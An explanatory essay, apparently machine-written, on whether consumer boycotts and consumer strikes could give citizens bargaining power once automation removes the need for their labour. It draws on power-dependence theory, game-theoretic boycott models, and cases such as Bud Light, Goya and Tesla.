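# Does withholding consumption give citizens bargaining power in a fully automated economy?

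## What does it mean to bargain by not buying, and why would automation change it?

Citizens can put economic pressure on a company or a government by refusing to work or by refusing to buy. Strikes, the better-known method, work because employers cannot produce without workers. If machines can do their jobs, the employer loses nothing when workers strike. A common reassurance is that employers will still need people as customers, since goods that nobody buys are worth nothing to whoever owns the machines. On this view, the public can still put pressure on owners and governments by withholding its spending, however little work it does.

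Demand-side leverage is the power to win concessions by threatening not to buy. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a particular company or government in order to change its behaviour. In a consumer strike, many citizens stop buying anything beyond necessities to put pressure on the government or on owners as a group. Someone boycotting one coffee chain can buy coffee from another, but a consumer striker has to go without.

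In a fully automated economy, machines can do all the work that production needs, so no firm or government depends on human labour. People might still have jobs, because customers sometimes want a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, gives the example of Starbucks, which moved towards replacing its coffee shop staff with technology that had existed for years, then turned back. Imas expects work to shift towards care, teaching, hospitality and the arts, where the human presence is part of what the customer pays for. Fernando Borretti responds to that forecast in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, arguing that people would still lose their power. If every podcaster and personal chef went on strike, he writes, nothing would happen. Bargaining by not buying would matter a great deal in that world, because people would have wages to spend but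 could not put pressure on anyone in power by striking.

### From Reuther's robots to Reich's column

The best-known version of the claim is a story about Walter Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, from 1946 to 1970. In the popular telling, Henry Ford II shows Reuther round a newly automated factory in the 1960s and asks him how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars.

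Parts of that story are inaccurate. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations for the website Quote Investigator, found that Reuther did claim to have had such a conversation, but in the early 1950s and with someone he called "one of the management people" or a company official. Reuther did not say it was Henry Ford II. The earliest record, O'Toole (2014) reported in *Quote in the News*, comes from a conference on automation that the union held in November 1954. On this evidence, Reuther is the only source for the exchange.

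The manager's joke and Reuther's answer concern different kinds of power. The joke is about labour. Robots do not join unions, so the owner of a factory full of them has no union to fear. Reuther does not dispute this, but talks about sales instead. His answer shows that a company could lose by replacing its workers, but not whether the workers could use that loss to get anything from the company.

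In the 1950s, employment grew alongside automation, so nobody had to find out whether people could still bargain by not buying once machines had replaced their work. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, called the fears of automation "just plain silly". According to his figures, recorded in Time's *Automation*, the number of American telephone operators rose by 79% between 1940 and 1950 despite the spread of dial phones, and the number of car workers doubled in 14 years. Machines raised output while people kept earning the wages they used to buy it. Fairless's examples are good evidence about partial automation, but they are not evidence about an economy that no longer needs workers.

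Robert Reich, the US labour secretary from 1993 to 1997, revived Reuther's question for the AI boom in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026). He starts from the $3.2 trillion of AI deals struck in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. He argues that AI companies are worth little without demand for what they sell, and that demand requires people with incomes, which would disappear if AI destroyed millions of jobs. He rejects shorter working weeks as a solution because he expects companies to pay four days' wages for a four-day week. The gains would then go to a shrinking group of owners, and everyone else would have less money to buy what the machines can produce.

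Reich's remedies include wealth taxes that pay for childcare and healthcare, a public fund that owns half of all AI shares and sends every citizen a yearly dividend, and a universal basic income financed from corporate profits. He gives only a partial reason why the people in charge would agree to any of them, which is his hope that AI's leaders will realise "how much they will need a consuming public". This turns Reuther's retort into a political forecast, and Reich offers little support for it in the column. He assumes that the need is real and strong enough to move owners, and he reports that the leading AI executives have so far proposed nothing. He also doesn't describe citizens organising to withhold their spending. He is counting on owners' foresight, which is weaker than leverage because no one would be pressing owners who fail to see the problem.

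### How income and spending circulate

The claim is appealing because of the way money moves through today's economy. Households sell their work to firms and the state for wages. They spend most of those wages on what firms produce, and firms use the revenue to pay wages again, with a profit left over for their owners. The state taxes wages, purchases and profits, and puts the money back by hiring people, buying from firms and paying transfer income, which is money people receive from the state rather than from work or property. A worker is therefore also a customer and a taxpayer, so an employer or government that ruins its workers damages its own revenue.

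American household consumption ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026) reported that this was 67.6% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Governments and businesses account for most other spending. The household share can be smaller, as in 1944, during the Second World War, when it was less than half.

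The income figure to watch is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, which has been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% of the output of non-farm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Phillips (2026) showed in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that it peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. In a November speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the decline from 2001, after decades between 60% and 65%.

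A broader measure covers the whole economy, including government, but leaves out the self-employed. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, on this measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' share can shrink without their pay falling if profits grow faster, as they have. Hourly pay after inflation fell by only 0.1% over the year to the second quarter.

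Household spending already depends on more than wages. Employees' pay and benefits come to roughly $16.4 trillion a year, in an economy with a GDP of about $33 trillion. Even if employees paid no tax and saved nothing, that would cover only about three-quarters of household consumption. The rest comes from the earnings of the self-employed, dividends, rents, pensions, transfer income and borrowing. Retired people and shareholders are customers without being workers, and an economy could in principle have many more people like them. The figure for household consumption also overstates what people could refuse to buy, because it includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

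*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the same circuit to explain why economies have served ordinary people tolerably well. In its example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because growers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and she has money mainly because she too does work that somebody wants. If AI does that work instead, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and without redistribution on a scale that no country has tried, households lose most of their buying power. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" for the larger process, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as each comes to depend less on them.

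The United States is still a long way from full automation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour of work rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as the average pace since 1947. Hours worked had not begun to fall either, and in the second quarter they were 0.2% higher than a year earlier.

### What firms and states have needed from people

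Ordinary people supply several things to those who hold power over them, including their spending as customers. Borretti lists ways to withhold others: factory workers can halt production, lorry drivers can halt the whole economy, police can stand aside while a protest brings down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. In his formula, a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either threaten violence or withdraw their work. The formula leaves out buying. If the reassuring reply is right, buying belongs in the formula and would still give people power once their work was no longer needed.

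Full automation affects these contributions very unevenly.

| What people supply | Who has needed it | Does full automation remove the need directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Firms and the state | Yes, by definition |
| Soldiers and police | The state | Yes, once machines can fight and keep order |
| Taxes | The state | In part: taxes on wages disappear along with wages, but the state can still tax profits and purchases |
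| Custom | Firms, and states that tax sales | No, though most people lose the wages they buy with |
| Votes | Elected governments | No: the right to vote does not depend on having a job |

The entry for taxes is the hardest to settle. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented, a worry that other writers call the intelligence curse. Citizens would still have the legal right to vote, but a government that needs nothing else from them might find it easier to ignore elections or make them meaningless. Borretti grants that democracies could continue through inertia but calls the arrangement fragile.

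He admits that his account has a weak point. If power comes from material work, politics should have grown more authoritarian as employment moved into services, but the opposite happened. He answers that the remaining material workers can still stop everything, as strikers do in France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, and that their power protects everyone else. He concedes that this answer is hard to test, because it predicts no visible change until machines replace the last of those workers. The history of democracy therefore does not yet show how much of citizens' power came from their work and how much came from other sources, including their spending.

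### Affording, being needed, and winning

Much of the confusion about customers' power comes from treating three questions as one: whether people can still afford to buy, whether anyone needs them to buy, and whether refusing to buy wins them anything. Reich moves through all three in a single column. He shows at length that people may run out of money, assumes that AI companies need customers who have money, and ends by hoping for concessions.

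Whether people can afford to buy depends on how they get their income. A Fortune (2026) article on Imas describes the worst case, in which automation removes most jobs, the displaced workers have nothing to spend, and the owners already have all they want, so demand collapses and the economy shrinks. Imas himself thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. Kulveit and colleagues allow that even as labour's share of income falls towards zero, citizens without wages might live well on company shares, redistribution or a basic income.

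Citizens might still have money in an automated economy but matter little as customers. In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff writes that even Henry Ford understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford, whereas today's AI billionaires plan to sell to the AIs themselves. This is a critic's account of other people's intentions and weak evidence of what they will do, but it identifies an assumption that Reuther and Reich share, which is that the buyer has to be a member of the public. An alternative buyer is anyone who buys the output that boycotters refuse, whether the state, other firms, the rich or foreigners. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people keep considerable purchasing power while almost all activity goes into running and expanding AI systems. A citizen there could afford a comfortable life, but the largest companies would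 lose very little if she stopped spending.

Even where sellers need customers, a refusal to buy can fail. A town's only grocer needs the townspeople as customers, but they need food sooner than the grocer needs money. To win something, the people refusing to buy have to act together and hold out longer than the target can bear the loss, and the target has to be able to end the loss by giving them what they ask. Borretti argues that Soviet citizens were weak, even though the state depended on their work, because it watched and censored every means of communication, so they could not organise to withhold that work. A consumer strike would face the same obstacle, and he expects AI to make surveillance far more effective, with the equivalent of a skilled intelligence analyst assigned to each person.

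## What decides whether a refusal to buy hurts the other side?

A refusal to buy hurts most when the seller badly needs the sale and has no other buyer. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on these two conditions in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person or group, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and give way to another.

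Richard Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. That power equals B's dependence on A, which he writes as P(ab) = D(ba). B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for the money and effort that switching takes. Dependence usually runs both ways, so a second equation, P(ba) = D(ab), gives B's power over A. In a boycott, the company depends on its customers for revenue and the customers depend on the company for goods.

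Emerson illustrates the theory with two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns, and neither dominates. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them. The child with two playmates now gets his way more often, although the other child is as good a playmate as before. Similarly, a company that can sell to another buyer needs its existing customers less, so they lose bargaining power even if they are as numerous and angry as before.

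According to Emerson, the weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger side controls, find another source, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives. He places trade unions under the last, because workers who act together stop the employer from playing them off against each other. If a union includes everyone who can do the job, the employer has nobody left to hire. Customers can combine too, but a company facing a united public may still have other buyers, who have no reason to join.

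### Putting a number on the loss

Emerson's theory gives the direction of each effect but no amounts. For a company that sells to households, the loss in each period is roughly:

**loss = w × R × m × (1 − a)**

R is the revenue the target normally gets from households in that period. Even a large company has a small R if it sells mostly to governments. Boycotters withhold a share w of this household spending.

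The margin, m, is the share of the price left after subtracting the costs the company avoids by not making the sale. It is usually larger than the profit margin in the company's accounts, because rent and debt payments continue whether or not anyone buys. A software company that spends almost nothing to serve one more user has a margin close to 1. A supermarket's margin is much lower, because it can order less from its suppliers when customers buy less.

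The last term, a, is the share of the refused output that alternative buyers take. Some of them may be supporters of the company who deliberately buy more, which is called a buycott. A small buycott can offset a large boycott. In a market with ten equally popular brands, each boycotter withdraws only the tenth of their spending that went to the target, while each supporter can shift to it the nine-tenths that went to its rivals, so one supporter can offset nine boycotters.

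Suppose a food company sells households $100 million of food a month at a 30% margin, and a tenth of the households stop buying. If nobody else wants the food, the company loses 30% of $10 million, or $3 million a month in profit. If hotels and exporters buy half of it at the usual price, the loss is $1.5 million, and if they buy 90%, it is $300,000.

Other buyers may insist on a discount. If they pay a fraction d below the usual price, the loss becomes w × R × [m(1 − a) + a × d]. Selling half of the refused food at 10% off would leave the company $2 million a month worse off. Reselling helps the company only if the discount is smaller than the margin.

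Because the terms are multiplied, the loss is zero if any one of them is zero. Even if every household joined the boycott, the company would lose nothing if another buyer took all its output at the usual price. The formula covers only lost sales, so it understates how much is at stake for a company that also fears for its reputation with investors, staff or regulators.

### Who can hold out longer

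Whether a company gives in depends on the cost of giving in as well as its monthly loss. Suppose the boycotters want the food company to adopt a cleaner process, at a one-time cost of $12 million. A company that cares only about money would compare that cost with the total it expects to lose from the boycott.

| Share of refused food sold elsewhere at the usual price | Loss per month | Months until the loss reaches $12 million |
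|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 4 |
| Half | $1.5 million | 8 |
| 90% | $0.3 million | 40 |

If the company expects the boycott to last six months, it should give in when it cannot resell the food and wait when it can resell half. The size of the demand also matters. A concession that cost $4 million a month would always be more expensive than a boycott that cost $3 million a month, however long the boycott lasted. Citizens who asked for a large and permanent share of an automated economy's income would need to threaten a very large loss.

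Philippe Delacote (2011), in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts*, treats a boycott as a war of attrition, a game in which both players lose something in every round until one of them quits. Consumers go without something they like, and the firm loses profit. Each side quits when it would lose more in another round than winning is worth, and the side that reaches that point later wins.

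Delacote, an economist at the French agricultural research institute INRA, concludes from this game that close substitutes help boycotters because they make holding out less unpleasant. He also concludes that committed environmentalists will boycott for longer, but may have bought little from the polluter to begin with. In *Contributions of game theory to the analysis of consumer boycotts*, he rates the chances of success as quite low because the consumers who buy most, and so can hurt the firm most, also have the most to give up.

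His main example is the campaign against uncertified tropical timber. Buyers can easily switch to certified wood because one plank is much like another, which makes the campaign look promising. But the consumers who care about it live mainly in rich countries, and only about 20% of logged tropical timber is exported. Even if half of the foreign buyers refused it, w would be only about 10%, and loggers could try to sell the refused wood at home.

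Competition between sellers makes boycotts easier to sustain. Georgy Egorov (2018), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that boycotts work better in competitive industries, and contrasts these with airlines. People announced boycotts on Twitter after a passenger was dragged off a flight, but such boycotts rarely catch on.

The same competition protects owners as a group. Haan (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts*, models rival firms that can lower their risk of a boycott by doing what consumers want, at a higher production cost. A boycotted firm loses, but its rival gains more because it faces weaker competition and has more power over its customers. The threat of a boycott can therefore raise firms' expected profits, so an investor with shares in both firms might not lose money from it.

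A consumer strike avoids this problem because the money does not go to a rival. But the strikers have no substitutes, so they are likely to tire sooner than people who have changed brands.

How long boycotters can hold out also depends on where they get their money. If the target is their employer, or a state that pays them transfer income, it can cut off their income while they boycott it, and they could then hold out only as long as their savings lasted. Emerson's second equation applies here because the boycotters depend on the target for income as well as goods. A company whose losses the government covers could wait almost indefinitely.

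### Why people leave boycotts to others

The share of spending withheld, taken as given so far, is hard to raise in practice. In *The Boycott Puzzle*, John and Klein (2003) ask why anyone takes part in a boycott at all, since each consumer is too small to affect the outcome and can free ride, which means enjoying the result without joining. In the food company's case, a household that refuses to buy $100 of food a month accounts for $30 of the company's $3 million in lost profit. It would get the benefits of the cleaner process even if it kept shopping as usual.

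*Temporary Boycotts as Self-Fulfilling Disruptions of Markets* (James Peck, 2016) summarises John and Klein's model, in which people join a boycott only if they significantly affect the firm's decision, wrongly believe that they do, are extremely altruistic, or get something from taking part, such as a clear conscience. The last motive seems the most realistic for a boycott with millions of potential members. People who join for that reason may stop once they feel better about themselves, whether or not the target has changed.

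*Why we Boycott* reports a study of consumers during a boycott of a multinational firm that had closed factories. People who thought the closures were egregious were more likely to join the boycott, but only a minority of them did. The desire to make a difference also predicted joining. An opinion poll showing widespread anger is therefore a poor guide to how many people will stop buying.

Free riding also weakens boycotts that have already begun. Zheng (2019), in *Non-organized boycott*, models a boycott as a war of attrition between a monopolist and, at first, two consumers. In each period, everyone still fighting loses something and decides whether to carry on. A consumer who quits cannot return, but avoids further losses and still gets a smaller prize if the other consumer wins. Each consumer therefore wants to be the only one to quit. When Zheng lets the number of consumers grow without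 limit, each one becomes more likely to give up, while the firm becomes only slightly more likely to yield. In the model, boycotts of a very large firm attract some participants but hardly ever succeed, even if the prize for free riders is small.

The model is a doubtful guide to real campaigns because it implies that a boycotter is more likely to quit when her boycott hurts the firm more. When a single consumer is left, the probability that she quits in any period is m/(m + v), where m is now the firm's cost of fighting for one period and v is what winning is worth to it. If winning is worth nine times the cost, she quits with a probability of 10%. If the firm's cost rises until winning is worth only four times as much, the probability rises to 20%. The reason is that the model assumes each side quits just often enough to keep the other undecided about going on. Zheng's point about free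 riding is easier to believe than the exact probabilities.

The consumers in Zheng's model have no organiser, and adding one changes the result. Peck notes that a large activist group avoids the individual's free-rider problem because its own efforts affect the firm. Innes (2004), in *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition*, models an environmental organisation that can threaten two competing firms of unequal size with a boycott. Sometimes the threat alone leads a firm to commit in advance to green production. When a boycott does occur, it is either small and persistent against the small firm or large and brief against the large one. Zheng reads this as evidence that larger firms are easier to defeat, the opposite of what happens when unorganised consumers face a giant monopolist.

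Early joiners can make up for some of the missing organisation. Delacote expects that some people will join almost any environmental boycott and that, if there are enough of them, they will persuade the undecided that joining is worthwhile. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* describes research by Hahn, which similarly concludes that committed consumers can get a boycott past its high starting costs, with campaign groups coordinating them. Both accounts suggest that mass participation is possible, but it requires people to find each other and see what others are doing, which a government that watches all communication could prevent.

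Self-interest can also sustain a boycott in special cases, such as Peck's model of a monopolist that sells a durable product over two periods without knowing how much customers are willing to pay. If everybody waits, the firm learns nothing from its early sales and on average charges less later, so each customer gains by waiting as long as the others do too. The firm may even cut its first price to avoid this. Peck compares this to a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. But his customers want only a lower price and intend to buy in the end, so nothing in the model would make a selfish person hold out for a political demand.

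Egorov and Bård Harstad model activists, a firm and a public regulator. According to Zheng's summary, private campaigning helps activists and harms firms when there is no regulator, but has the opposite effects when there is one. A likely reason is that a firm can offer a modest voluntary change to prevent a law that would have required more. Boycotters backed by a responsive government may therefore do better to press for the law, an option they lack if the government itself is the target.

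### When not buying frees resources for the other side

All these models assume that a lost sale hurts the seller or, at best, does no harm. But a government facing a consumer strike can benefit from lost sales, depending on whether a shortage of inputs or a shortage of buyers limits production. The Hungarian economist János Kornai drew this distinction in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979), which traced socialist economies' simultaneous shortages of consumer goods, housing, materials and labour to common causes. In a resource-constrained economy, firms have willing buyers but not enough inputs to serve them. In a demand-constrained economy, firms could produce more but lack buyers.

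Patnaik (2020), in *Demand-constrained versus supply-constrained systems*, distinguishes demand-constrained from resource-constrained economies by what happens when spending rises. In a demand-constrained economy, output and employment go up, with very little increase in prices. In a resource-constrained economy, extra spending cannot raise output because no idle resources are left to produce more. A consumer strike cuts spending, so its effect on output also depends on the kind of economy.

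Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which households buy 70 and the state buys 30, and households then go on strike by buying 10 fewer. If the economy has idle capacity, output falls to 90. Firms lose the profit on those 10 units, and the state loses the tax on them. The state gains nothing in return, because it could already have ordered more from the idle factories without taking anything from households.

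In a full-capacity economy, the state may have wanted 40 units but been able to get them only by taxing households or outbidding them. When households stop buying 10 units, the state can take those units and reach 40 while output stays at 100. The strikers have cut their consumption as a tax rise would have forced them to, and gained nothing in return. John Maynard Keynes based his plan for financing Britain's war effort on the same reasoning, since output that households did not consume was available for the war.

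Output that citizens refuse to buy benefits its new buyer more than its seller. A company at full capacity probably already sells to whoever pays most, so it can usually expect, at best, to replace the lost sales at a similar price. In the loss formula, a is then close to 1 and the company's loss is close to zero. A government that wants the output for itself can end up better off.

A refusal to buy hurts the other side less if the resources it frees can be put to other uses. An empty hairdresser's chair is no use to an army, but a data centre used to answer customers' questions can switch to government work almost at once. One industry can also be at full capacity while others stand idle, so a consumer strike could hurt some owners and not others.

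Market economies usually have slack. Apricitas' *Capitalism and the Surplus Economy* describes Kornai's view that capitalism runs with surplus inventories, capacity and workers, and rarely reaches the limits of supply. Successful boycotts in such economies are therefore weak evidence about an economy at full capacity, where refused output would quickly be put to another use.

Against either kind of target, a refusal to buy can be expected to win concessions only under these conditions:

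1. **The target needs the sales.** Household spending provides enough of its profit or tax revenue that it would miss the money.
2. **There is no alternative buyer.** Nobody else, including the target itself, has a use for what households refuse at close to the usual price.
3. **The target does not control the boycotters' income.** It cannot answer a refusal to buy by stopping their wages or transfer income.
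4. **The boycotters can outlast the target.** They can go without for long enough that giving in becomes the cheaper choice.
5. **Enough people take part.** The number who actually stop buying, after free riding and any buycott, is large enough to cause a serious loss.

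## When have boycotts changed what companies do?

Companies gave in to between a quarter and just over a third of the prominent American boycotts that researchers have counted. Few seem to have done so because of lost sales, and bad publicity appears to have worried them more.

Much of the evidence comes from Brayden King, who studies organisations at Northwestern University. His *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of the 144 companies in his sample (37%) conceded. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a success rate of about 25% for his later study of the same years. Part of the gap may be because the 25% figure counts boycotts rather than companies,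 and one boycott can have several targets.

King counted a company as conceding if it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised, within six months, to meet their demands, so some of the companies he counted may not have kept their promises. Companies conceded more often when the press covered the boycott heavily, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. NewsOne reports that an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

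*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes a boycott that succeeded even though the company's sales stayed strong. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group with over a million members, called for a boycott of Disney because it employed few Latino executives. The story ran in all the leading national newspapers, and Disney's share price dropped 3.48% below its expected level. Disney then announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top executive positions, and the group ended the boycott.

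Toyota gave in even faster in 2001, when Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. The company withdrew the advertisement and promised to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%. Neither concession cost much compared with the company's revenue. These cases are therefore weak evidence that boycotters could win a large and permanent share of a company's income.

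### What boycotts do to share prices

King's 2011 study covers 133 boycotts with 189 targets, all of them companies listed on the stock market. For each target, he used the 239 trading days before the boycott to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. He then calculated how far they departed from that pattern on the day of the announcement and the day after:

**abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)**

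Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. If a is zero and b is 1.2, the share should rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If it rises by only 0.7%, its abnormal return is −0.5%.

The average target lost 0.46% of its market value over the two days, which would be $92 million for a company worth $20 billion. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, so the effect of any single boycott would be hard to tell apart from normal share price movements.

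When the Kellogg School announced the study, it claimed that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national press coverage. King's own estimates are smaller, with each earlier article lowering the return around a new report by a further 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. In his model, the share price rises slightly at first and falls only as reports accumulate. Few boycotts received enough coverage for that fall, since newspapers published an average of only 0.6 further articles about a boycott after its announcement.

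Boycotts led by large organisations received over ten times as much further news coverage as those led by informal groups, and a celebrity's support multiplied coverage almost fourfold. Neither the type of leadership nor celebrity support affected the initial fall in the target's share price. That fall was larger for large companies and smaller for companies near the top of Fortune magazine's list of admired firms, though the admired firms attracted more coverage later.

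Later studies also found losses for shareholders. *Assessing the Efficacy of Consumer Boycotts of U.S. Target Firms* (2019), an analysis of 125 boycotts between 1978 and 2017, found that they reduced shareholders' wealth on average. *Ideology-Driven Social Media Opinions and Market Responses to Polarizing Boycotts* (2025), a doctoral thesis, found that share prices fell 1% in the seven trading days after a politically divisive boycott took off online, and 2.3% within 60 days.

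Share prices reflect what investors expect shoppers to do, and investors can be wrong. Sonal Pandya and Rajkumar Venkatesan warn in the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War* that share prices and surveys usually disagree with actual buying. King himself says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. He gives the example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC, who were unlikely to have been buying its chicken before.

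### How shoppers respond

Purchase records show that many people do act on their opinions, some by buying more from a company that takes a political side and others by buying less. Conway and Boxell (2024), in *Consuming Values*, used card payments covering about a fifth of US consumer spending to study companies that took sides on issues such as abortion and racial justice. They inferred cardholders' views partly from the donations of more than 30 million people to political groups and charities. They used each company's past sales, and sales at thousands of other firms in the same period, to estimate what it would have earned had it not taken a side.

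*Consuming Values* (2026), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, gives results for 116 such stances. If a quarter of consumers had heard of a stance, donors who agreed with it spent about 19% more at the company in the month of the announcement, and those who disagreed spent 12% less. The company's total revenue rose by about 3%. Some of the change in spending was still visible a year later.

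Most stances had much smaller effects because fewer people knew about them. A stance known to a quarter of consumers would have been the fourth best known in the data. Conway and Boxell assume that people who have not heard of a stance do not react to it. If so, the opponents who did hear of it must have cut their spending by about half to produce a 12% fall among all opponents, but there were too few of them to produce a larger one.

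The balance also depends on who the customers are. A company that sold only to these two groups of donors would gain from its stance unless opponents accounted for more than about 61% of its sales. Companies tend to choose stances that their customers already like, so the average gain of 3% is a poor guide to what would happen to a company that offends most of its customers.

*Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?* (Dube, Lee and Wang, 2026) found a similar split in visits to shops after bad news about a retailer's environmental, social or governance (ESG) record. Visits fell in the counties where people cared most about such issues and rose in the counties where they cared least. On average, visits did not change significantly. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026), the data covered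 more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks.

Sales of individual products show a clearer reaction. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026), which uses barcode-level retail sales, found that bad environmental or social news about a firm significantly reduced demand for its products. Both results could be right, since switching brands takes less effort than switching shops.

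In 2020, a buycott more than made up for a boycott of Goya, an American maker of Latin American foods. Its chief executive had angered many Latino customers by praising President Trump. Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% over two weeks, as Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* reports. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by 56.4%, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), and first-time buyers made up 16.9% of sales. The increase disappeared after three weeks.

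To join the boycott, Goya's regular customers had to give up products they liked, while Trump's supporters only had to buy a few tins of beans. Commenting on the research, Bronnenberg and Dube (2022) note that calls for a boycott had almost no effect, especially among Goya's core customers. Liaukonyte told MPR News (*Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023) that the boycott worked best for products like beans, which other brands also sell, and less well for Goya's adobo seasoning.

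A buycott does not always outweigh a boycott. Conway and Boxell describe a study by Painter of visits to Walmart after it supported stricter gun control. Visits rose in counties likely to agree and fell in counties likely to disagree, and the overall effect was negative.

### Two boycotts that cost a lot of sales

Bud Light lost far more than most boycotted brands. In April 2023, conservatives called for a boycott of the beer, then the best-selling in the United States, after it worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. By mid-May its weekly sales were nearly 25% lower than a year earlier, ABC News reported, while sales of Coors Light and Miller Lite were up more than 20%.

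*The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarises research by Aljoscha Janssen, an economist at Singapore Management University, who tracked household purchases. Regular Bud Light buyers bought 34% to 37% less of it. They replaced about half of that volume with other beers and did not buy noticeably more wine or spirits. Shops and bars also gave the brand less space as sales fell, so it lost some customers who had never joined the boycott.

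Nobody organised a successful buycott in support of Bud Light. Axios puts this down to the chief executive's response, and ABC News reported that the company had also annoyed supporters of LGBTQ rights. The company put two marketing executives on leave and returned to advertisements with traditional American themes. These were real changes, but it is hard to call them concessions. *The Bud Light "Brand Divorce" Part 4*, by MASB, an industry body for marketing standards, points out that the boycotters had made no demands that the company could meet. MASB regards the episode as a lasting loss of preference for the brand.

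Bud Light had dropped to third place in U.S. beer sales by July 2024, according to Fortune's *Bud Light, the former king of beer sales, has slipped to third* (2024). *AB InBev shifts Bud Light marketing as U.S. sales decline continues* (Ryan, 2026) reports a forecast of 12.7 million barrels for 2026, down from 15.8 million in 2024. The boycott cannot explain all of this decline, because sales had peaked at 41 million barrels in 2007 and 2008. AB InBev, which owns Bud Light, has also recovered some of the loss by moving advertising money to another of its beers, Michelob Ultra, which is now the best seller. Drinkers who switched from Bud Light to Michelob Ultra were still buying from AB InBev.

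Tesla's losses were larger still. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, estimate that Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the US from October 2022 to April 2025 if not for the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. By the first quarter of 2025, it was selling about 40% of the cars it would otherwise have sold. Nearly all of the lost sales went to other electric and hybrid cars.

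The economists compared new car registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters, before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The damage to Tesla was greatest in the most Democratic counties, as expected, since Democrats had been much more likely than Republicans to buy Teslas. But Tesla had been gaining ground in those counties before the purchase. In one of their two main methods, the economists assume that this trend would have continued, which would exaggerate the loss if Tesla was already running out of likely buyers there. In the other, they compare Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties and get a similar result.

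Republican buyers did not make up for the Democrats who stopped buying Teslas. The share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% in August 2021 to 75% in March 2025, but Gillingham and colleagues cite survey research that found no matching rise in conservatives' support for Tesla. Unlike praising Musk in a poll, joining a buycott of Tesla would have required each participant to spend tens of thousands of dollars.

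Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla investors pleaded with Musk at the start of 2025 to step back from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and pay more attention to the company. He left the government at the end of May. It is unclear how much the loss of customers contributed to his departure, because his appointment allowed him to work only 130 days a year. Many of those customers had also stopped liking the brand and were not bargaining for anything.

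### Demands that a company can and cannot meet

The Israeli cottage cheese boycott of 2011 is a better example of bargaining, because the customers wanted something the sellers could easily give. The price had risen steeply since 2006, and people organised on Facebook to stop buying until it came down. *Consumers' Activism* (Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel, 2017) estimates that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Prices fell at once and were still low six years later. They stayed lower than shoppers' sensitivity to price could explain, which suggests that the companies also feared bad publicity, lawsuits or government intervention.

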